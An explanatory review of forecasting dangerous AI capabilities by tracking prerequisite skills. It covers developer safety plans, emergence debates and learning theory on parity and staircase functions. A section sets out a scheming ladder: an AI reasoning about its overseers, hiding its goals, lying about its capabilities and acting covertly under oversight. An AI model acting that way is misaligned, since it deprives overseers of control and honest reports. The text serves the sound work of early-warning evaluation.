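# Forecasting dangerous composite capabilities by tracking their learned prerequisites

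## The idea of early warning from prerequisites, and what must hold for it to work

Some abilities that people fear in AI systems combine several simpler ones. To break into a company's network without help, for instance, a system must find a weakness, write code that exploits it and keep to a plan over many steps. Such an ability is called a composite capability, and the simpler abilities are its components. A prerequisite is a component that a system must learn before it can learn the whole. The idea of early warning from prerequisites is that developers gain time to prepare if they can detect the prerequisites before a system is capable of the whole. Whether this works depends largely on how neural networks learn.

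A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values, set by a number called the seed, and then shows the network examples. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of steps. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, which they can test later.

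In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Later training, on demonstrations, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers, turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, and these weights form its attention pattern. A circuit is a set of parts inside the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field with a focus on safety. Such work could help with early warning because a component might appear inside a network before it affects any test score.

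### Precursors in developers' safety plans

Developers already rely on a version of the idea. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, read the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found one procedure for dealing with models that do not exist yet:

1. Work out how future systems could cause harm.
2. Decide which precursor capabilities would appear before the dangerous ones.
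3. Design proxy tasks, meaning tests that stand in for those precursors.
4. Try to get the current model to do the tasks.
5. If a model ever shows the precursors, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley list seven assumptions behind using precursors as an early warning. The method assumes that evaluators have thought of every way the next models could do harm, and that they can draw out whatever ability a model has. It also assumes that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous capability and that the proxy tasks measure them well. The gap in compute (the amount of calculation used in training) between the precursors and the dangerous capability must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Evaluators must also track everything that raises capability, including data quality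 and algorithms, and the forecasts they make from this information must be accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could justify some of these assumptions. Tracking the inputs seems feasible to them if companies report honestly. They accept that one capability must precede another in easy cases, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door, but they know of no good method for showing this in general. They also worry about the compute gap between the precursors and the dangerous capability. The two might share an underlying cause and arrive together, or a small increase in scale might take a model from a few of the precursors to all of them. There is also no track record of forecasts, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one.

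A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes how early warning could work or fail. In the intended case, a test detects the precursor and developers act. The warning fails if the dangerous capability follows so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or if it arrives without a precursor. The paper adds that a finished model that narrowly fails at a component may learn it from material in its prompt, so warning time measured in training steps can disappear once people start using the model.

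This 2024 judgment concerns what developers could prove at the time. It doesn't establish how often models learn the components before the composite capability, but researchers can check this wherever they know the components.

Pistillo and Stix (2024) are more hopeful in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They want developers to break each dangerous capability into "precursory" ones and to tell government AI safety institutes as soon as a test finds one. They base this approach on the event trees used in nuclear safety engineering, and they define a precursory capability strictly, as a "but for" skill without which the larger action is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to pick locks. Lock-picking requires precision and a knowledge of mechanisms, and before that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix group such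 skills into zones that are progressively closer to a red line. Company capability thresholds, by contrast, mark levels that need not be causally linked to one another.

Their worked example is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. At the far end from the red line a system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Closer in, it can reason that others have oversight over it and that its goals differ from theirs; then that discovery would make success less likely; then it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its capabilities; then it can do so under strong oversight. A system that cannot reason about others affecting it, they point out, cannot reason about the need to undermine their oversight. (Apollo Research, where both work, has also run a back-test of precursor tests for scheming.)

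The zones come from analysis rather than measurement, which Pistillo and Stix would presumably accept, since they offer the table as an illustration. Some of the ordering is almost true by definition, because any system that can act covertly under strong oversight can act covertly. The simpler skill therefore can't appear after the harder one, but the two could appear at the same time, and a warning requires the simpler skill to appear first.

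There is also an argument that warnings will be short even if every underlying skill improves gradually. People usually care about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system can outwit its overseers, and the answer can change quickly while the skill improves slowly. Suppose a chess engine gains 50 rating points every year. Under the standard rating formula, its expected score against a fixed opponent stays below a tenth until it is about 380 points behind, passes a half when the two are level, and exceeds nine tenths once it is 380 points ahead. The engine can therefore improve steadily for decades before it catches up, with little change in its match results. The problem may be worse if one component skill lags behind the rest, because the others will have had longer to improve by the time it arrives. But anyone tracking the engine's rating instead of its match results would have seen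 that it was catching up, which is the reason to measure components.

### Six conditions

Put together, these arguments give six things that early warning needs.

1. A known decomposition. Somebody has to write down the components before the composite arrives, and the list has to include the ones that matter.
2. Components learned first. They have to arrive before the composite by a margin that one can measure. A tie gives no warning.
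3. No route around them. If a model can do the whole task in some other way, the absence of a component shows nothing. This is most worrying for systems acting on their own, which might succeed by means that no human would try.
4. Visible components. A test or an internal measurement has to register the component once it is there. Barnett and Thiergart give a case where it did not: GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in one benchmark, and 71% on a single attempt once other researchers had given the same model better tools and instructions.
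5. Enough lead. The emergence point is the first checkpoint or model at which a capability passes a fixed score, and the lead is the training steps, compute or calendar time between a warning and that point. How much is enough depends on how often developers test and on what they have to do when the warning comes.
6. Few false alarms. A false alarm is a warning in a case where the capability never arrives.

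Barnett and Thiergart focus on missed dangers and say little about false alarms, but the vault example shows why false alarms matter. Burglary requires hand-eye coordination, but so do surgery and table tennis, so an alarm that sounds for everyone with good coordination is useless. When a component is more basic, we can be surer that the composite capability requires it, but its appearance is weaker evidence that the composite will follow. A developer who stopped work at every such alarm would soon start ignoring them.

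A precursor is any observable sign that tends to come before a capability, whether or not the capability requires it. Pistillo and Stix's precursory capabilities are prerequisites by definition, while the precursors in Barnett and Thiergart's procedure are prerequisites only if the assumption of necessity holds. Pretraining loss, for example, is a precursor but not a prerequisite. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same body of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On four of these (two collections of multiple-choice exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), the models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. A loss approaching 2.2 would have been a useful sign, but loss is an average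 over all the training text and not part of the skill of answering an exam question. The 2.2 figure also does not carry over to models with different training text or a different tokenizer.

A model that lacks a prerequisite cannot have the composite capability, whereas one that lacks a mere precursor is only less likely to have it. Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening. Blocking a prerequisite should prevent the composite from appearing, while suppressing a precursor may have no effect.

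### One training run, or one model after another

A forecaster can use early checkpoints from a training run to predict later ones in the same run. Architecture, data and seed then stay fixed, and the lead time is measured in training steps. A forecaster can also use finished models to predict the next model, which may differ in size, data and method. The safety plans mostly concern this second kind of forecast, which gives a longer lead in calendar time but has a weaker basis. Barnett and Thiergart give a reason to want warnings within a run as well: training a misaligned model and using it internally could lead to a loss of control before the finished product is tested.

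In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of model size and random seed in Pythia, an open family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, and searched every run for the checkpoint at which the model first got a given prediction right. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned this earlier on average, but the timing varied a good deal between seeds at the same size.

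So a forecast across models has to be given as odds, while a forecast within a run can use what that run has learned so far. The two kinds of forecast are not entirely separate, since checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss. But those scores average over many questions, whereas Baherwani and colleagues tested single predictions, which probably explains why chance is much more visible in the later work.

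### The arithmetic of a ten-step task

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate of each step | Whole task, steps independent | Whole task, any dependence between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
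| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

When the success rate on each step improves from 0.5 to 0.7, success on the whole task barely changes. An improvement a quarter that size, from 0.9 to 0.95, raises it by 25 percentage points. The slope of the curve is 10*p*⁹, about 0.02 at *p* = 0.5 and 3.9 at *p* = 0.9, so the same small gain on each step has roughly 200 times the effect at 0.9 as at 0.5. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no change for a long time and then a jump, while tests of the individual steps would show steady progress throughout.

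The same calculation gives the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Setting *p* to the power *H* equal to one half gives *H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 7 steps at *p* = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relation for any target success rate and concludes that small gains in accuracy per step, which look like diminishing returns on short tests, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model finishes. The derivation assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy is constant and that the model doesn't correct its mistakes.

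Real steps are not independent, and the table's last column shows how much this can change the success rate of the whole. Suppose ten parts each succeed in 90% of attempts. If all ten fail on the same 10% of attempts, the whole succeeds 90% of the time. If each part fails on a different 10%, the failures cover every attempt and the whole never succeeds. Testing the parts separately cannot distinguish these cases. The whole can do no better than its weakest part, and no worse than one minus the sum of the failure rates (or zero, if that is negative). For ten parts that each succeed 99% of the time, this gives a range of 0.90 to 0.99. At 90% each, the range is 0 to 0.90, which is nearly useless for predicting when the whole capability will appear.

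Prerequisites are still valuable because they set an upper limit on how often the whole task succeeds. If one part never succeeds and the task can't be done without it, the whole task never succeeds, however the other parts depend on each other.

Accuracy can be lower or higher than the simple product. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the accuracy of long, repetitive outputs with the formula exp(−β₀*N*α^(*N*−1)), where *N* is the length, β₀ a basic error rate and α a factor for the correlation between errors. When α equals 1, this is the independent product. When α is above 1, accuracy falls faster than the product, and splitting the output into separately prompted pieces can help. A model that notices its mistakes does better than the product. If it can spot a failed step and try once more, a step success rate of 0.7 becomes 0.91, and success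 on the ten-step task rises from 0.03 to 0.39. Noticing mistakes is therefore an eleventh component of the task, and it is easy to leave off the list.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) called this pattern multiplicative emergence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained diffusion models, a type of image generator, on pictures of large or small circles and triangles in red or blue. The training set held four of the eight combinations, and the hardest test was the small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties. Simple classifiers judged shape, size and colour separately, and a picture's score was the product of the three probabilities. The models learned shape and size early, but colour only at about the 40th pass through the data, when the ability to draw small blue triangles suddenly appeared.

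They also offer a toy model. If each of *n* basic abilities has probability *p* of being learned at every step, independently and for good, the chance of having all of them after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01, that chance reaches one half after about 69 steps for one ability, 270 for ten and 495 for a hundred, so the delay grows only logarithmically with the number of components. The model assumes that composing the abilities takes no time, so the composite arrives at the same step as its last component. A developer who waits for all ten of ten components before raising the alarm therefore gets no warning, while one who raises it at nine gets 100 steps on average, with a wide spread.

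### Whether the jumps come from the metric

The same arithmetic can also be read as showing that the jump is a product of the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, and a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right, the score is roughly that chance to the power *L*, and its rise looks abrupt. This formula assumes that the tokens are independent, and the paper concedes in a footnote that they are not really.

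"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gives good but limited evidence that many apparent jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper also rescored four GPT-3 models' outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by the number of wrong tokens, and the jump became a steady improvement. With larger test sets, even small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. A large enough test of a whole task can therefore also give early warning. The ten-step task succeeds about once in 35 attempts when *p* = 0.7 per step, and about once in a thousand when *p* = 0.5.

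The effect persists in better models. *StepBench* (2026) asks models to put the steps of a procedure in order. GPT-5.6-sol got the exact order right in 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. A score for how close the model's order was to the right one fell less, from 86.8 to 76.6.

Okawa and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues studied much the same mathematics in the same year and drew opposite lessons. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the all-or-nothing score makes a smooth process appear to jump. Okawa and colleagues think the additive score is misleading, because it suggests progress towards a picture that the model still cannot draw. For safety, both seem right about different things. A cyberattack that fails at its ninth step has failed, so the all-or-nothing score tracks harm, but the additive score is better for forecasting.

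Later work has found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du and colleagues rescored their exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold at a loss of 2.2 remained. They also responded to one of the 2023 results, which used the Brier score, a measure of squared error in the predicted probabilities. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. At losses above 2.2, the models' scores were improving but were still no better than 0.75, and a model can improve in this range by spreading its guesses more evenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where predictability does not depend on the metric.

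In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. To rule out the metric as the cause, they switched to a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A single run at each size, which is all anyone can afford with large models, could therefore show a jump or a smooth rise depending on the seed. On this evidence, the average over many runs is much more predictable than the one model a developer trains.

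*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before calling a jump real: use a continuous score, separate easy items from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal measures that move before the visible change. Baherwani and colleagues come close to carrying out the last check. In their runs, the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. In the same interval, several attention heads changed from nearly uniform patterns to recognisable ones. Copying the new patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the gain, so the rest of what the task needed must already have been in place and could in principle have served as an early warning. The attention patterns themselves provided no warning at the available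 checkpoints, which were a thousand steps apart for most of the run.

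## Parity and staircase functions: when parts guide learning and when they do not

Nobody has a complete list of the computations behind a language model's predictions, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned them in a fixed order. With a mathematical function, researchers know the parts in advance, and if the function is simple enough, they can also prove which part a network learns first and how long the next one takes.

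### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of *n* random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of *k* of them, so it is +1 when an even number of those *k* bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner sees inputs and labels and has to work out which *k* bits matter.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and somebody already knows the first two bits.

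| What the first two bits are | Label if x₃ = +1 | Label if x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | +1 | −1 |
| Only x₁ positive | −1 | +1 |
| Only x₂ positive | −1 | +1 |
| Both negative | +1 | −1 |

Every row contains one label of each sign, and x₃ is equally likely to take either value, so knowing x₁ and x₂ does not help predict the label. The same is true of any other two of the three bits, but all three together determine the label.

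A learner that tries sets of bits has the same problem. The product over the right set always matches the label, but the product over any other set matches it exactly half the time, even if that set is wrong by a single bit. The learner therefore can't use the match rate to distinguish a nearly correct set from a completely wrong one.

This makes parity a hard test for gradient descent, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They compare gradient descent to a statistical-query learner, which learns only from averages over all examples, not from single ones. Each query specifies a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and returns its average to within a tolerance τ. A gradient is also an average over examples, with some sampling error.

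A query helps with a candidate set only if its average would shift by more than τ when that set is the right one. Products over different sets are uncorrelated, so the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² correlations can exceed τ. The number of candidate sets grows as *n*^*k*, so the learner needs at least about *n*^*k* × τ² queries. With 50 bits, *k* = 3 and τ = 0.1, there are 19,600 sets and each query can test at most 100 of them, so the learner needs at least 196 queries. With *k* = 10, there are about 10 billion sets, and the minimum rises to about 100 million queries.

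The bound applies to this kind of learner, not to the problem. About *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify the set. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination (the school method for simultaneous equations) finds the set quickly, because it works with exact examples instead of noisy averages.

### Progress that is invisible in the loss

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of *k* bits out of *n*, where *k* was 2, 3 or 4 and *n* was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, which is close to the statistical-query limit. In almost all cases, the error stayed near one half for most of the run and then dropped abruptly.

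Two results suggest that this is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one from outside. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first step as on any other, so a few runs out of many should finish almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The finishing time also depended mostly on the random starting weights (the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs) and very little on which examples came later.

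The gradient contains weak information about which bits are relevant from the beginning. If a neuron starts with equal weights on all bits, the average gradient is slightly larger on the relevant bits than on the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It is of order *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), or about 1/*n* for *k* = 3, and gradient descent adds it up over many steps.

They also analyse a simplified network in which the whole process fits into one equation. The input bits come in *k* groups, each with one relevant bit, and the network multiplies together *k* weighted sums, one per group. All weights start at 1. The average gradient on the irrelevant bits is zero, and the relevant weights share a value *w* that grows as

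d*w*/d*t* = *w*^(*k*−1).

For *k* = 3 the solution is *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The error depends on whether *w* outweighs the other bits in its group. In a group of 100, the other 99 typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, which gives these values:

| Time *t* | Relevant weight *w* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
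| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |

By the halfway point, the weight has doubled but the error has barely changed. Barak and colleagues prove that when *k* is three or more, the fraction of the time spent above 49% error approaches one as the groups get larger.

In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually during the plateau. It behaved differently when the network trained on meaningless labels, which matters for false alarms. Someone tracking the weights could therefore have seen the parity coming for much of the run without knowing the right bits beforehand, whereas the loss alone would have given almost no warning. Tests of component skills would have been useless here because a network learning a three-bit parity has no two-bit skill that shows up in its answers. The only visible prerequisites are inside the network.

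### Staircases

The picture changes if the target contains easier parts. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) compared two targets in *The staircase property*, both on inputs of 30 bits. One was the product of ten bits. The other was the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

whose last term is that same product. They trained the same five-layer network on each, with the same settings. It learned the sum almost without error but made no progress on the product alone. In the successful run, the network learned the terms in order of length. Abbe and colleagues call such a sum a staircase.

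The reason can be seen in the gradient of a single neuron. Take the short staircase *f* = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and a neuron that outputs *a*σ(*u*), where *u* = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is the weighted sum of its inputs and σ is a fixed non-linear function. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent on the squared error moves each weight at the rate

dwᵢ/d*t* = *a* × average of [*f*(x) xᵢ σ′(*u*)].

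If the weights are small, σ′(*u*) is approximately s₁ + s₂*u* + s₃*u*²/2, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the first three derivatives of σ at zero. The square of a random bit is always 1, and a product of different bits averages to zero, so a term has a nonzero average only if each of its bits appears an even number of times.

For the weight on x₁, the product *f*x₁ equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The 1 survives even when all weights are zero. For the weight on x₂, *f*x₂ equals x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃, and every part of this averages to zero until it meets a matching bit from *u*. The first match is x₁ with w₁x₁. For the weight on x₃, the first surviving terms need two bits from *u*. To leading order,

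- dw₁/d*t* ≈ *a* s₁
- dw₂/d*t* ≈ *a* s₂ w₁
- dw₃/d*t* ≈ *a* s₃ w₁(w₂ + w₃)

So w₂ cannot move until w₁ has grown, and w₃ cannot move until both w₁ and w₂ have grown. If *a* and the derivatives all equal 1 and the weights start at zero, the three weights grow as *t*, *t*²/2 and *t*⁴/8. At *t* = 0.1 they are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125.

For the pure parity x₁x₂x₃, the product *f*x₁ is x₂x₃. Its average is zero, and so is its average with any single bit from *u*, which means that the terms with s₁ and s₂ both vanish. What remains is dw₁/d*t* ≈ *a* s₃ w₂w₃, and the other two weights follow the same pattern. Each weight waits for the other two, and if all start at exactly zero, none ever moves. Real networks start with small random weights of about 1/√*n*, so the push on each is about 1/*n*. For a product of *k* bits it is about *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), the same order as the Fourier gap. (The same lack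 of partial credit underlies one account of why attention circuits form abruptly.)

A staircase function is close to the best case for early warning because the decomposition is known and the model learns the parts in order. Each part shows up as a correlation in the model's output, first with x₁, then with x₁x₂, and so on, so a monitor would not need access to the weights.

### Merged staircases and leaps

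A target's parts can help even if it isn't a perfect staircase. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) call a function a merged staircase if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit not in earlier terms. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ qualifies. So does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the four single bits come first and the product adds no new bits. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not qualify, because its second term adds two new bits.

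They prove that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a network to learn the function from a number of examples proportional to *n*. The proof applies directly only to networks with one hidden layer and a very large number of neurons, each with a small effect on the output, trained on each example once.

The second of the two merged staircases makes it hard to list the prerequisites for x₁x₂x₃x₄. Depending on the other terms in the target, a network can learn this product by way of x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, or from the four single bits without first learning any two-bit or three-bit product. In this theory, the network needs to find the relevant inputs, so a monitor that tested only for x₁x₂x₃ could miss that the network was close to learning the full product.

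There are also merged staircases that the network never finishes learning. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, swapping the first bit with the second and the third with the fourth leaves the function unchanged. For large *n*, the weights on these bits start out effectively at zero, and the symmetry then keeps the weights on x₁ and x₂ equal throughout training. The network therefore can't favour x₁x₃ over x₂x₃, although only x₁x₃ belongs to the target. A monitor that tracked x₁ and x₂ would raise a false alarm, because the network would learn them but not the rest. If the coefficients of the terms are drawn at random, the probability of such a case is zero.

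*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) estimates how much a missing step slows learning. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from a few random examples. The paper measures the gap between steps by the function's leap, which is the largest number of new bits that any term of the target adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. A merged staircase has leap 1 and a pure parity of *k* bits has leap *k*. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training steps should grow as *n* to the power leap − 1, or as *n* itself if the leap is 1 or 2.

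| Target with eight relevant bits | Leap | Growth in steps | Value at *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁⋯x₈ | 8 | *n*⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| x₁⋯x₄ + x₁⋯x₈ | 4 | *n*³ | 10⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₈ | 1 | *n* | 100 |

The last column leaves out constants, so only the ratios mean much. Adding one intermediate term lowers the figure by a factor of 100 million. Kernel methods, which only reweight a fixed set of features, need on the order of *n*⁸ examples for each of the three targets because they can't build new features from ones they have already learned.

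The general formula for training time is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs instead of random bits. Their proof trains the hidden layer before the output layer, caps the size of the weights, and assumes that each term of the target contains the previous one. In the paper's experiments, both layers are trained together without the cap, and learning still follows the predicted stages.

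### Plateaus between the stages

One of these experiments used 100 input bits and the target x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄, whose jumps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the first term in roughly *n* steps, the next two in about *n*³ steps each, and the last in about *n*⁴. The loss hardly changed between learning one term and the next.

This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle point the gradient is tiny, so training is very slow while the weights on the next group of relevant bits gradually grow. Once those weights are large enough to matter, the loss falls quickly as the network fits the new term, and training arrives near the next saddle.

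This implies that a large jump gives a long early warning. A developer who saw x₁⋯x₉ appear in this experiment would have had about *n*⁴ steps before x₁⋯x₁₄ appeared. But a flat loss doesn't indicate how much of the plateau is left, and the proofs suggest that inspecting the weights may not help much either. Abbe and colleagues show that for a single product, if training stops early enough, no weight has moved by more than a small fraction of its starting size. At that point, even the best possible output layer on top of a narrow hidden layer would explain almost none of the target.

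I think the theorem is consistent with the gradual movement that Barak and colleagues measured, though the two seem to conflict. In the theorem, "early enough" means a stretch shorter than the whole by a power of log *n*, so visible movement could still occur later in the plateau. The experiments on hidden progress also used small inputs, where powers of log *n* are not very informative.

Later work finds the same staged learning in tasks where partial knowledge does reduce the loss. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on 32 tasks, each combining a parity unique to that task with a parity shared by all 32. The two are combined with NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. The loss on one task first fell to about half a bit, stayed there, and then dropped sharply.

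The half-bit level follows from the rule. A network that knows only the private parity has no loss when that parity is 0, because the answer must be 1. When the parity is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. Each case occurs half the time, which makes the average loss half a bit. With a NAND, a monitor could therefore have inferred from the plateau that the network had learned one component but not the other. If the rule had been another parity, learning the first component alone would not have changed the loss.

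Averaging the loss across tasks can hide the plateaus. In a separate run with 64 independent two-bit parities of different frequencies, each task's loss dropped sharply at its own time, but the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times broader than the typical drop for a single task. A developer who tracked only the overall loss would have seen smooth improvement.

### Hierarchies that need depth

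The leap results assume that only a few bits matter, however long the input is. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) remove this limit in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. Their hierarchical staircases grow by combining whole terms instead of adding single bits. The list of terms starts with the individual bits. At each level, it gains every term of the target that is a product of at most *D* terms already on the list, for a small fixed *D*. If every term of the target eventually joins the list, the function is a hierarchical staircase.

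With eight bits and *D* = 2, an example has these levels:

1. x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
2. x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
3. x₁x₂⋯x₈

The terms double in length at each level, so a product of 1,024 bits is only ten levels up. Ren and colleagues prove that a network with enough layers can learn any such function using time and data that grow polynomially with the number of bits, levels and terms, and with the inverse of the smallest coefficient. They also prove that no network with a fixed number of layers can closely approximate functions like the example when they have many bits, if the network's activation functions are smooth and its weights are not too large.

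The theorem is limited evidence about the order of learning because its proof trains the network one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer picks out new terms from combinations of those that the layers below have found. A third-level term can't appear before the third layer is trained, so part of the order comes from the training method. The theorem shows that learning in stages is efficient, but it doesn't show whether a network that trains all its layers at once would go through the same stages.

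A monitor could easily have tracked the layer-by-layer procedure by reading the finished terms off each layer in turn, but ordinary training doesn't follow such a schedule.

### Sixteen bits with and without their parts

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes an experiment with ordinary training. Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit corresponds to its own set of four task bits, and the sets don't overlap. When only one control bit is on, the label is the parity of its four task bits. When all four are on, the label is the parity of those 16 task bits together.

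Forty networks were trained on a mixture of the four parts and the composite, in equal shares, and another 40 on the composite alone. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and training ran for up to 2 billion examples. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite, usually within 200 million examples, while none of those trained on the composite alone did. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were composite ones, so the successful networks had seen far fewer composite examples than the networks trained on the composite alone.

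The mixture is a curriculum, meaning training data that contains easier versions of a task. It helps so much because it shrinks the search. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a network that has already learned the four small parities only needs to combine four values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer did worse. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite, and they learned it much more slowly. But they still did better than networks trained without the small parities, so layered composition can't be the whole explanation.

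This is good evidence that the parts were prerequisites within the budget of 2 billion examples. It doesn't show that the composite can't be learned without them, since a long enough search would find the 16 bits. Learning the composite without the parts can be possible in principle but take too much compute to be practical, and a larger compute budget could make it practical.

A monitor could have used the control bits to test each part separately, and in the training run that the paper plots, the network learned all four parts before the composite. But the monitor might also have raised false alarms. Thirteen of the 40 networks with the parts in their data failed to learn the composite in time, and a warning would have been false for any of these that had learned all four parts. Michaud and colleagues also call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that in many fields developers train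 good specialised models on narrow data alone.

### When frequency sets the order

A fixed order of learning does not by itself show that one skill depends on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, which they call the domino effect. The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its frequency would suggest ten times as long.

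Their explanation is that the two tasks compete for the same updates. Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the size of a step depends little on the size of the gradient. While the common task has the larger gradient, it determines the direction of nearly every step. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks and the rare task determines the direction instead. In a simplified model with plain gradient descent, the delay of the rare task grows in proportion to its rarity. With an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the rare task takes at most about twice as long, however rare it is. The delay with Adam falls between these two cases.

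Liu and colleagues condense this into an equation for *u*, the share of a skill that the network has not yet learned. Each skill improves at a rate proportional to *pu*, where *p* is its frequency, divided by the sum of *pu* over all skills plus a constant for wasted effort. For any two skills, u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁) at all times. When the network has learned 99% of the first skill, it has learned 37% of the second if the first is ten times as frequent, and less than 5% if the first is a hundred times as frequent. The order of learning looks stricter as the difference in frequency grows, although neither skill uses the other.

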